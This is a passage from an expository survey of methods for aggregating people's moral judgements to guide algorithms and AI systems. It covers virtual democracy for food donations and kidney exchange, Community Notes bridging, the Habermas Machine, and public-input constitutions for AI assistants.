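The experiments on personal models were less encouraging than the arithmetic, because the personal codes in PRISM-X did only slightly better than pooled training. Personal models also bring back the problems of flattery and of telling people only what they already believe. Halpern and colleagues note calls to limit personalisation.

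When a group needs a single decision, a separate model of each person is not enough. A van-load of bread can go to only one pantry, so 412 Food Rescue still has to combine its participants' views, however well it models each of them.

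## Predicting a community's moral verdicts from its members' judgements

Virtual democracy decides a case by using models to predict how each member of a group would vote, then combining the predicted votes. 412 Food Rescue uses it because it can't poll its donors, drivers and pantries about every donation. The models learn from people's answers about who should get the food, so the result is meant to be a collective judgement.

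### The Moral Machine

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, broke the method into four steps:

1. Collect comparisons. People see pairs of outcomes and pick one from each pair, ideally a few dozen times each.
2. Model each voter. An algorithm fits a model to one person's choices, and the model can then rank outcomes that this person never saw.
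3. Summarise. The developers combine the individual models into one that gives quick answers.
4. Vote. When a new case comes up, the system works out from the summary how the voters would rank the available outcomes, and applies a voting rule.

They tried this on data from the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a driverless car with failed brakes and asked which of two groups it should spare. About 1.3 million people had made 18 million choices there. The features of each outcome were whether the people at risk were in the car or on the road, whether they were crossing legally, and the number of each of 20 kinds of character, including pregnant women, female doctors and dogs.

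Each voter's model scores an outcome by a weighted sum of its features. The scores predict choices much as in the Bradley–Terry model, but the curve is steeper, so an outcome that scores 1 point higher than another has an 84% chance of being chosen over it instead of 73%.

Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the weights of all 1.3 million individual models into one summary model, because a car with failed brakes has no time to run them all. The car picks the outcome that scores highest under the average weights. The researchers prove that the usual voting rules, applied to the summary model, would all rank that outcome first or tied for first. Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, get similar results under weaker conditions, and suggest that a designer can therefore defend one decision by citing the merits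 of many rules.

This agreement is less reassuring than it seems, because the summary has already removed the disagreements among voters that lead voting rules to different results. For example, if the majority preferences of three voters form a cycle, averaging the voters' weights hides it, as does fitting a reward model.

Averaging can also overturn a majority. Suppose two voters lean slightly towards outcome A, by 0.2 points each, and a third favours B by 1 point. A would win a vote two to one, but the average voter favours B by 0.2 points, so the car picks B. The third voter has more influence because their choices are more predictable, but that doesn't necessarily mean they care more.

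Noothigattu and colleagues tested the second step on simulated voters, whose real preferences they knew. With ten features, the fitted models picked the right group winner from five options 84% of the time when each voter made 30 comparisons, and 92% of the time when each made 100. With twenty features, the figures fell to 75% and 88%. Visitors to the Moral Machine had each answered about 14 questions involving more than twenty features, so many of their individual models were probably rough.

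On the real data, the researchers could test only the summary. It picked the same winner as a vote among the individual models 98% of the time with two options and 95% with ten. But nobody knows how the 1.3 million people would have voted on those cases, so these figures don't measure whether the system agreed with them. Kim and colleagues later improved the predictions by assuming that all voters' weights come from a common distribution, which lets each person's answers help estimate everyone else's weights. As a side effect, such methods pull the estimates for people who gave few answers towards the average voter.

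### Food donations and kidneys

The food charity's system did not need the summary, because it had only a few dozen voters and did not have to decide in a split second. Lee and colleagues drew the voters from four groups: donors, recipient organisations, volunteer drivers and the charity's staff. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted about 90% of their choices. When a donation arrives, each model ranks hundreds of possible recipients, and the system combines the rankings by Borda count.

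When the researchers ran the algorithm on past donations, it distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without losing efficiency. Participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs and considered the resulting algorithm fair. Building the models also revealed inconsistencies in how the charity's managers made decisions. However, the comparison used historical data, and people may trust an algorithm more just because they helped build it. Lee and colleagues also found that how participants built their models may have influenced the beliefs they expressed.

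Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues used public opinion more narrowly in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, which appeared at a conference in 2018 and in a journal in 2020. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that treats the most patients, and several sets often tie. According to Noothigattu and colleagues, 289 online workers compared eight simplified types of patient, and the researchers turned their choices into one weight per type. The algorithm breaks ties by adding up the weights of the patients in each tied set, so public opinion affects who gets a kidney but can't reduce the number of transplants.

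This design doesn't use a vote, and Noothigattu and colleagues object to how it uses the weights. Suppose three types of patient have weights of 9, 4 and 1. People then choose the first type over the last 90% of the time, but that doesn't make a transplant for the first type nine times as valuable as one for the last. The algorithm treats the weights as amounts of benefit, so it ranks treating one patient of the first type and one of the last, for a total of 10, above treating two of the middle type, for a total of 8. The workers compared only single patients, so nobody asked them to choose between pairs.

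A follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), allowed for differences between people's priorities. In simulations, its algorithm satisfied the survey participants' preferences better than the earlier algorithms did.

### How prediction errors reach the decision

A model that predicts nine votes in ten sounds good enough to decide by majority. Whether it is depends on which votes it gets wrong. Let s be the share of members who would really vote yes to a measure, a the chance that the model misreads a yes vote, and b the chance that it misreads a no vote. Then

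predicted support = (1 − a) × s + b × (1 − s)

If the model misreads 25% of yes votes and 5% of no votes, predicted support is 0.05 + 0.7s, where s is the share of members who would vote yes. That exceeds one half only when s is above about 64%, so the system rejects measures that 60% of members support. If the model misreads 20% of each, predicted support is 0.2 + 0.6s, which exceeds one half exactly when s does. Here are both models applied to 1,000 members, of whom 600 would vote yes.

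| | Misreads 25% of yes, 5% of no | Misreads 20% of each |
|---|---|---|
| Yes votes read correctly | 450 | 480 |
| No votes misread as yes | 20 | 80 |
| Predicted yes votes | 470 | 560 |
| Members read correctly | 83% | 80% |
| Result | Fails | Passes |

The model that predicts more members' judgements correctly is the one that gets the decision wrong. A developer choosing on accuracy would pick that model, and adding more members would only make the wrong result more certain. The developer could correct for the bias by checking the model against some real votes and measuring the two error rates separately. The 47% predicted support would then be corrected to (0.47 − 0.05)/0.7, or 60%. This works only if the error rates are the same in the new case as in the ones the developer checked.

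With more than two options, the voting rule also matters. In *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, Kahng, Lee and colleagues (2019) asked which rules give the same result on predicted rankings as on the real ones. They assume that each predicted ranking is a random distortion of the voter's real one, and that its probability shrinks by a constant factor for every pair of options it puts in the wrong order. If the factor is one half, the prediction correctly orders two neighbouring options 67% of the time, the first and fifth options on a voter's list 89% of the time, and the first and eleventh more than 99% of the time.

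Under this assumption, the models mispredict weak preferences far more often than strong ones, which can flip a majority. Suppose 55% of voters rank pantry X one place above pantry Y, while 45% rank Y ten places above X. X would win a real vote between the two. But the models mispredict a third of X's supporters and almost none of Y's, so X gets only about 37% of the predicted vote. A Borda count puts Y well ahead in both the real and predicted votes, because each of Y's supporters adds ten points to its lead over X and each of X's supporters subtracts only one.

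Kahng and colleagues prove that the Borda count resists such errors in general. If one option leads another by a moderate margin in the real count, the chance that the predicted count reverses them shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. They also prove that no such guarantee holds for rules that follow the majority on every pair whenever the majorities form no cycle, a family that includes Copeland's rule. This is a good reason to use Borda in a virtual vote, but it shows only that the predictions will reproduce the real Borda result, which someone who thinks X should have won will still object to.

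The guarantee also depends on the models making independent errors of the same average size. If every model lacks the same fact, such as which pantries have a working fridge, the errors are all in the same direction and don't cancel out.

### Giving the same answer twice

Virtual democracy also assumes that there is a stable judgement to predict. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this by asking people the same questions repeatedly. Participants attended up to ten sessions over two weeks, and in each session they decided 60 times which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Six of the cases recurred with the patients and their features in a different order.

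In the larger of two studies, people gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time on easy cases. On the three controversial cases they gave a different answer 12–14% of the time, and only 5 of 52 people never changed an answer. People took longer when they gave a different answer, so carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason. They changed their answers most often when the two patients were nearly equal by their own priorities.

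These results limit how accurately any model can predict a person's answers. If somebody gives their usual answer to a case 86% of the time, even a perfect model of that person will get about one answer in seven wrong. People's answers are least reliable in close cases, which are also where a developer can learn most about how a person trades one feature against another.

Boerstler and colleagues then fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible cases, only slightly more than the 73% for models of two different people. Much of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from the fitting rather than from inconsistency in people's judgements. When the researchers simulated voters who always followed a fixed rule, the models of different sessions still agreed only 89% of the time.

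In a larger, later study, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers 6–20% of the time, depending on the case. The researchers sorted participants by whether their answers to repeated cases changed and whether the models fitted to their sessions changed. About 150 people were steady on both counts, and about as many were unsteady on both. When a neural network was trained on one person's answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unsteady group, and its predictions for that group mostly got worse over time.

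The steady participants changed too, relying more and more on the feature they considered most important. If they were getting tired, a developer should prefer their early answers, but if they were working out what they really thought, the late answers are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't settle which explanation is right, and that developers need to ask people for their reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem therefore applies to choices about kidneys as well as to clicks. Two weeks is a short time to look for changes in moral outlook, and none of the participants was deciding about a real patient.

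### Reasons that simple models miss

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public, who talked through three choices between kidney patients and explained which features mattered and why.

Half of them used thresholds or other rules that don't fit a simple weighted sum. Some had learned from the interviewer that patients on dialysis live 5–10 years on average, and counted time on the waiting list only once it approached that range. Such a person may ignore the difference between one year and four but care a great deal about the difference between four and seven. A model with a single weight per year treats the two differences as equal. Others cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many, or ignored small differences to make the choice manageable.

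People also reached the same verdict for different reasons. Some counted heavy drinking against a patient because it might damage the new kidney, others because they held the patient responsible for the illness. The two groups would agree about a patient who still drinks but might disagree about one who quit years ago. If the survey includes no former drinkers, the models of both groups will look the same.

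Four participants changed an opinion during the interview, and six were unsure of their decisions, some because the description left out information they wanted. A forced choice records hesitant and confident answers in the same way. More flexible models could represent thresholds, but they need more answers per person and still wouldn't show whether someone had thought the question through. Twenty interviews are too few to establish how common each way of thinking is, but enough to show that a weighted sum misdescribes some people.

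### One model for everybody, or several

Developers can train a single model on everyone's verdicts instead of modelling each voter. The best-known attempt is Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues released in 2021. They trained a language model on about 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, described in ordinary sentences. A user could type in a situation and get a verdict. Because a sentence can mention anything, Delphi is not limited to a fixed list of features, as the Moral Machine is.

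The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), describes Delphi more modestly, as a system that predicts the moral judgements of people in the United States. The paper reports that Delphi handled unfamiliar situations better than off-the-shelf language models, but had limited awareness of other cultures and absorbed widespread biases.

A pooled model also hides disagreement, as a reward model does, so a user who is told an act is "wrong" can't tell whether the community was split 60–40 or unanimous. With separate models, developers can see the split, try another voting rule, or give more weight to a group the survey under-represented, all without the retraining a pooled model would need.

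In their study of 404 people, Keswani and colleagues compared the two approaches on kidney cases. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on everyone's answers together. It made more errors than networks trained on one person's answers, for both steady and unsteady participants. The pooled and personal models were of different kinds, so pooling may not explain the whole gap. In PRISM-X, personal models barely beat pooled ones, perhaps because there was far less data on each person. Each participant in the kidney study answered at least 180 questions about the same eight features.

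The algorithm in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) assumes that members of a society agree on what each value means but give the values different weights. It sorts people into groups, fits one set of weights to each group, moves each person to the group whose weights fit them best, and repeats. It also favours groups that differ more from one another, so that it doesn't split people over small differences.

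The algorithm was tested on 388 Swiss rail travellers, each of whom had chosen between two routes nine times. A single set of weights for time, cost and comfort matched 80.7% of the choices, and three sets matched 84.5%. The largest group, about 262 people, cared almost only about comfort. Another 88 cared mostly about time and included far more business travellers than average, although the algorithm had no information about the purpose of the trips. The remaining 38 cared about cost.

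An improvement of four points is modest, and we should expect some improvement whenever a model has more groups. Choosing a train is also hardly a moral question. People may agree on which of two trains is faster, but they often disagree about what a moral value means, as the PRISM participants did about truthfulness. If one person understands fairness as helping the neediest and another as first come, first served, they disagree about what fairness means rather than how much weight to give it.

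### Who votes, and on what

Critics object that the voters in these systems are often the wrong people. Visitors to the Moral Machine chose to take part, and the workers who compared kidney patients had no particular connection with transplants. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* recommends more representative samples and perhaps giving extra weight to doctors, policy-makers and people in the exchange. Noothigattu and colleagues reply that the food charity's voters were well informed and answered with great care. But the four groups did not include the people who eat the food, and somebody still has to decide how many votes a driver gets compared with a pantry.

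The questions can also be too simple. Like the earlier surveys on driverless cars, the Moral Machine left out probabilities and degrees of injury. Its comparisons included gender and profession, and a visitor who thought a car should ignore both could express that only by trying to ignore them in each choice. In interviews by Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, almost all participants said without prompting that characteristics such as race, gender and religion should play no part in who gets a kidney. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that the choice of features is contentious, and they think better data would fix several of the weaknesses in this first version of the system.

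Better data won't help people who object to the question they are asked. *What if I Don’t Like any of the Choices?* uses the assignment of pupils to schools to argue that collecting individual preferences may hold back social and distributive justice. A parent can rank the schools on offer but can't use the ranking to say that the city should improve the worst one. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), a review of 80 research papers on participatory AI, finds that most projects consult people about particular settings and leave the key design decisions to others. Lee and colleagues went further by letting people shape the algorithm's goals.

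### Outvoted minorities

Under majority voting, a majority that always agrees wins every decision. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton made this criticism of virtual democracy in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023). In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2024), Chandak, Goel and Peters respond with voting rules that share decisions out over time, so that a group that makes up 20% of voters and always agrees gets about 20% of the decisions.

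One of these rules, Sequential Phragmén, divides a load of 1 for each decision among the voters who approve of it, and picks the option that keeps the largest total load on any voter as low as possible. Suppose three of four voters always want the food to go to the neediest pantry, and the fourth always wants it to go to the nearest. In the first round, choosing the neediest pantry would give its three supporters a load of a third each, while choosing the nearest would give its one supporter a load of 1. The neediest pantry therefore wins the first two rounds, which brings its supporters to two thirds each. Another win would bring them to 1, the same load the fourth voter would have if the nearest pantry won. Each pantry wins one of the next two rounds, so after four rounds the neediest has won three times and the nearest once.

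Chandak and colleagues tried such rules on the Moral Machine data. They trained a model for each country and let the models vote on new cases. The resulting decisions satisfied the countries much more equally than those of a single model trained on the same number of answers from each country, except when the countries largely agreed.

Sharing out decisions works best when the members have different but acceptable priorities. Two identical cases can get opposite verdicts because it is another group's turn, and this is easier to accept in decisions about bread than in decisions about kidneys. Sharing out decisions also protects every minority that votes together, including one that wants to discriminate. A community would have to exclude some options before the vote, whichever voting rule it used.

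### Predicted votes as moral guidance

The most basic objection is that predicting what people would say does not establish what the car or the charity ought to do. Because ethicists have not agreed on principles that a programmer could write down, Noothigattu and colleagues propose using society's aggregated opinion instead. They would use the vote only when the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle it. Designers could add ethical principles as people come to agree on them, and use the vote for the remaining cases.

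Conitzer and colleagues argue that combining many people's views may produce a morally better system than relying on any one person's, because individual mistakes cancel out. This works for mistakes that differ from person to person, but a prejudice that most voters share remains in the combined verdict. If the models predict that prejudice accurately, the system will apply it more consistently than the voters would.

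Of the 20 people interviewed in the kidney study, 13 thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted it introduced cautiously and with substantial human oversight.

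## Finding positions a divided community can endorse

Virtual democracy works with options a designer has chosen. If a group splits 60 to 40 on every option, accurately predicting its votes will only reproduce the split. Other methods look for a position both sides could accept, by giving people a chance to change their minds or by searching for statements nobody had thought to put to a vote.

### Polls before and after discussion

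People answering an ordinary poll may never have considered the question, and they give the first answer that comes to mind. The political scientist James Fishkin devised deliberative polling to find out what people would think about an issue if they had a good opportunity to consider it. Organisers poll a representative sample, give its members information and opposing arguments, have them discuss the issue in small groups, and then poll them again.

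Revel and Pénigaud (2025) point out in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that the second poll describes a hypothetical public. Most citizens have not spent a weekend on the subject, so a politician who followed it might be acting on a view that few voters hold. Participants also still choose only among the organisers' options. If the organisers ask whether a city should build a road or a tram line, discussion may move votes from one to the other, but participants cannot vote for a bus lane that one of them suggests.

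On Polis, an online platform that Taiwan used to consult the public on rules for Uber, participants submit short statements and vote on one another's. The software then groups people who vote alike and looks for statements with support in every group. This is an example of bridging, which means favouring content approved by people who usually disagree. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) describes the aim of bridging as increasing understanding and trust across divides, and stresses that this does not require everyone to believe the same things.

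One of Polis's measures multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. Revel and Pénigaud give an example in which 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of statement A, while 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans approve of statement B. If the parties are the same size, A has more support overall, at 45% against 32.5%. Multiplying gives 0.08 for A and 0.105 for B, so B ranks higher, even though most people in both parties don't support it. A bridging score like this therefore has to be combined with a minimum level of support.

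### The Community Notes algorithm

The largest bridging system in use is Community Notes on X. Contributors write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Some notes now come from AI systems, but people still do the rating. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the algorithm that decides which notes the public sees. It predicts the rating that user u will give to note n:

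predicted rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- i(u) is how generous this rater is.
- i(n) is how helpful the note is, beyond what the other terms explain.
- f(u) and f(n) are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. As *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains, their product is positive when rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are not.

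The algorithm searches for the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings, without any information about people's politics. This puts people who regularly disagree about the same notes on opposite sides of the scale.

Suppose 90 raters with a viewpoint of +1 and 10 with a viewpoint of −1 rate two notes, and μ + i(u) is 0.3 for every rater.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the +1 side | 90 of 90 | 72 of 90 |
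| Helpful ratings from the −1 side | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Share of all ratings | 90% | 80% |
| Viewpoint of the note, f(n) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Helpfulness of the note, i(n) | 0.2 | 0.5 |

For note A, the formula gives 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 on one side and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 on the other, which matches the ratings. For note B, it gives 0.8 on both sides. X's main rule publishes a note only if i(n) is at least 0.4 and f(n) is between −0.5 and 0.5, so it can publish B but not A. Twitter's previous rule published notes that at least 84% of raters found helpful, and it would have chosen A.

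If the +1 side alone had rated note A, high helpfulness and strong partisanship would explain the ratings equally well. The algorithm resolves this by penalising large values of helpfulness, i(n), five times as heavily as large values of viewpoint, f(n). The note's ratings are 0.7 above what these raters usually give, and the algorithm minimises the penalty by attributing about 0.58 of that gap to viewpoint and 0.12 to helpfulness. A note therefore can't earn a high helpfulness score until people on the other side have also rated it well.

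The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that it has the same effect as adding about nine ratings that show no particular merit. In the table, i(n) is the value before this penalty. With 100 ratings, note B's score falls from 0.5 to 0.46, which is still high enough for the note to be shown. With 30 ratings of the same quality, it would fall to 0.38 and the note would stay hidden. Because of the penalty, a "helpful" rating from somebody who likes nearly every note can even lower a note's score, since it adds little evidence of merit but increases the number of ratings over which merit is averaged.

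The algorithm models only one dimension of disagreement, so it can't correct for one-sided support along any other. It may also reward contributors for conforming. In the version that Wojcik and colleagues describe, raters whose early ratings matched the eventual result less than 66% of the time lost their influence on the final scores. According to *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), people who rate a note helpful can still receive negative feedback if it ends up classed as not helpful. Raters who want a good record therefore have a reason to guess what others will accept.

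### Accuracy and coverage of the notes

Published notes seem to change minds. In a survey experiment in April 2022, Wojcik and colleagues found that Twitter users who saw a note were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet above it, with no detectable difference between Democrats and Republicans. Even with bridging, though, nearly 80% of Democrats found the notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. In tests on the live platform, people who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or repost the tweets.

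The algorithm measures agreement rather than accuracy. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. But in *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), an AI-based check of health notes differed from "helpful" ratings on correctness in 14% of cases, often because the cited source didn't support the note. A well-written note can evidently win approval from both sides even when its source is irrelevant.

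*Fact-check?* (2026) examined 19,042 posts that users had asked X's chatbot, Grok, to check. Notes that flagged posts Grok judged true were less likely to appear than notes on posts it judged false, and a smaller share of their ratings were "helpful" (47.8% against 54.7%). Both differences are in the right direction if Grok's verdicts are mostly correct, but the difference in ratings is small.

Most notes are never published. X published 91,670 (10.7%) of the 857,256 notes in Laprevotte's data, which were written between November 2025 and August 2026. Meta, which has adopted a similar system, had published 6% of more than 15,000 notes by September 2025, according to Engadget's *Meta asks the Oversight Board to weigh in*. Published notes on X take an average of 26 hours to appear, by which time most people who will see the post have already seen it. Before the US midterm elections in November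 2026, the monitoring company NewsGuard checked false election claims and found that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of them, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

Disagreement explains only part of this. Laprevotte looked at about 530,000 unpublished notes that passed every other check in a reconstruction of X's main algorithm but had too low a helpfulness score. A third of them had ratings good enough to pass, but too few of them. Among the older notes in that third, 44% got no further ratings from established raters after their first day. Hardly anybody had come back to look at these notes, so they had not failed to bridge a divide.

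Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once the evidence for it is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for five notes that X has already published. The measures include support and opposition on each side. When tested on past data, the rule added 35,945 notes. Raters X had picked at random rated the added notes helpful 85.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for the notes X had published. If the rule were used alongside X's own rule, one established account trying to cheat could suppress 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4%, but five accounts working together could get 17.7% of their targets published, up from 4.0%.

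Agreement across viewpoints also means less where people can't speak freely. *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, an opinion from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, supports such notes if they are fast, numerous and protected from manipulation. But it warns against introducing them under repressive governments or during crises and some elections.

### Bridging in feeds

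A platform can also rank its whole feed by bridging instead of engagement. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested this during the 2024 US presidential election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to a control group or to one of five ranking algorithms, and a browser extension changed their feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. Three of the algorithms came from a competition among researchers.

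| Algorithm | What it did | Fall in polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults, attacks and moral outrage | 0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones where liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Not significant |
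| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on public affairs with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added stories from 95 credible and politically varied news sources | 0.044 standard deviations |

The researchers measured polarisation, meaning dislike of people on the other political side, with questions about feelings and friendships. It fell by an average of about 0.03 standard deviations across the five algorithms. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 points, partly because they felt warmer towards the other party and partly because they felt cooler towards their own. The gap has been growing by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the change would undo roughly two and a half years of growth.

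The effect is small, and the evidence for it is not very strong. Stray and colleagues preregistered ten main outcomes, and the result for polarisation was significant at the 5% level. If none of ten independent outcomes had really changed, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one such result. But all five algorithms moved polarisation in the same direction, and two earlier experiments with different changes to people's feeds found reductions of 2.1 and about 1 point on the same scale.

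The results are also weak evidence for bridging in particular. Of the five algorithms, Diverse Approval is the closest to the idea behind Community Notes, but its effect was not significant. Add News, which had the largest effect, simply supplies good journalism. The experiment was too small to show that any algorithm worked better than another.

Use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The researchers don't know why. The increase on X suggests that a company won't always lose engagement by making its feed less divisive. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, two algorithms that introduced material from accounts people had not chosen to follow. The researchers detected no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other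 side or support for political violence.

So a feed can be slightly better for relations between two groups but slightly less pleasant to read. The team expects the effects would be larger if a platform adopted such rankings. The extension couldn't change feeds on phones, and journalists and politicians might change what they write if a platform's ranking rewarded different posts. The experiment couldn't test either effect. Some of the team are now building feeds of this kind for Bluesky, according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*.

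### The Habermas Machine

Community Notes and Polis can only select from what people have already written. If every note on a post annoys one side, none is published. A language model can write new statements, and in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind used one as a mediator. They named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that political decisions get their legitimacy from open public argument.

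The system works with groups of about five people:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age.
2. A language model drafts several statements that the whole group might accept.
3. A personal reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts. It relies on the member's written opinion and on earlier rankings of statements about other topics.
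4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks the best four drafts. It compares drafts in pairs and, if the majorities form a cycle, overrides the weakest ones.
5. The members rank those four drafts themselves, and the same rule picks a winner.
6. Everyone writes a criticism of the winner. The model produces new drafts that take the criticisms into account, and the group votes again.

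Steps 3 and 4 are a small virtual democracy, but the predictions only shorten the list. Wrong predictions may eliminate a good draft, but no draft can win without the members' own votes. The Schulze method also suits a language model that produces many similar drafts, because exact copies of a draft can't change the result as they can under the Borda count.

Altogether, 5,734 people in the United Kingdom took part. They preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators 56% of the time, and rated the machine's as clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the process. The final statements followed the majority's position but gave noticeable weight to the minority's criticisms. A virtual citizens' assembly, with members chosen to represent the UK population, produced similar results.

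A preference of 56 to 44 is modest, and most of the mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. The participants also never spoke to one another. Revel and Pénigaud object to the system's name for this reason, since Habermas's theory depends on people giving each other reasons and having to defend them. Some members may have moved towards the group statement because it was well written, or because the machine had presented it as the group's view.

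### A set of statements that represents everyone

When a group is deeply divided, a statement that everybody accepts may be too vague to be useful. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) therefore presents a method for producing several statements, each expressing a whole point of view. The method guarantees that any large enough group with a shared view is fairly represented among them.

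Suppose five statements are to represent 100 people. Each statement is assigned to 20 people, so any 20 people who agree have a claim to one. The guarantee is that if 20 or more people would all give some possible statement a score of at least 4 out of 5, at least one of them is assigned a statement that they score 4 or higher. This holds even if nobody has thought of the statement they would agree on.

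The method builds the list one statement at a time. A language model looks for the statement whose 20th most satisfied person likes it as much as possible. The method assigns this statement to the 20 people who like it most, then repeats the search with the remaining 80, then 60, and so on.

To see why this works, suppose 20 people would all score some statement at 4 or more. Just before the method first assigns a statement to one of them, all 20 are still available, so the model could choose their shared statement and satisfy 20 people to at least 4. It chooses the statement that does best by this measure, so all 20 people who receive that statement must score it at 4 or more. They include at least one member of the original group, so the group's members can't all be left with statements they score below 4.

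The proof assumes that the language model always finds the best statement and predicts people's scores perfectly. Neither is true, so Fish and colleagues tested the method on abortion policy. They drew five statements from the written opinions of 100 US residents, then asked another 100 how well the statements captured their views. After the researchers matched people to statements in equal groups, 84 of the 100 said their assigned statement represented them "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

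This is a good result on abortion, which divides Americans as much as any question. However, Revel and Pénigaud note that participants liked statements about as much when a language model wrote them on request, without the elaborate procedure. The procedure's advantage is its guarantee, which can matter most to a group that a careless summary would leave out. Even so, the guarantee doesn't entitle ten people with an unusual view to one of five statements for 100 people. And a list of five positions on abortion describes the disagreement but doesn't settle it, so somebody still has to decide what the law or the assistant should do.

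### Rules for AI from public input

AI companies write the rules their assistants follow, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Several projects have used the methods above to draw such rules from the public.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population, used Polis to propose and vote on rules for an AI assistant. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis identified two opinion groups, which agreed on most statements. The researchers kept the statements that had support in both groups and turned them into a constitution. About half of its ideas also appeared in Anthropic's own constitution, but it put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

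The researchers then trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's rules showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, such as age and disability, and did as well as the other model on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to reframe requests positively rather than refuse them. The two models' answers reflected similar political views.

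Anthropic had the final say. Its staff and partners decided whom to invite, which statements to remove as irrelevant or duplicated, and how to rewrite the rest as instructions for training. The model was an experiment that Claude's users never received, although Anthropic later took a principle on disability rights from the project for Claude's own constitution. Requiring support from both groups also left out the most political questions. Participants disagreed over whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, so the project's constitution included neither position. An assistant still has to answer questions where the two conflict, and its answers will then depend on its other training.

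For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked people to judge examples instead of general rules. More than 1,000 people from various countries ranked possible answers to sensitive requests and explained their choices. OpenAI had a model rank the same answers by its own rules, the Model Spec, and studied the cases where the rankings differed. Participants mostly agreed with the rules. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, adopted some, and rejected or postponed others. For example, participants were more willing than OpenAI to let the assistant write political material tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI kept its restriction because of the risk of mass persuasion. The exercise changed the text of the rules, but its effect on the models depends on how well OpenAI trains them to follow that text.

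Both exercises collected what people approve of, but little of the reasoning that connects one judgement to another. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that this is a serious loss. If one group ranks free speech above moderation and another does the reverse, the rankings make a moral disagreement look like a difference in taste. Written principles have a different weakness, which is that the text doesn't record what a rule was meant to protect. A rule against slurs, for instance, can lead a moderation system to ban members of a minority who are reclaiming a word used against them.

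Moral graphs are meant to keep more of that information. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman introduced them in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), with funding from OpenAI. A chatbot asks a participant how an AI should respond to, for example, a Christian girl who wants advice about an abortion. It keeps asking questions until it can write down what the participant would pay attention to when choosing a response. One person might consider what the girl's faith teaches, and another whether she is deciding freely. Each answer becomes a value in the graph.

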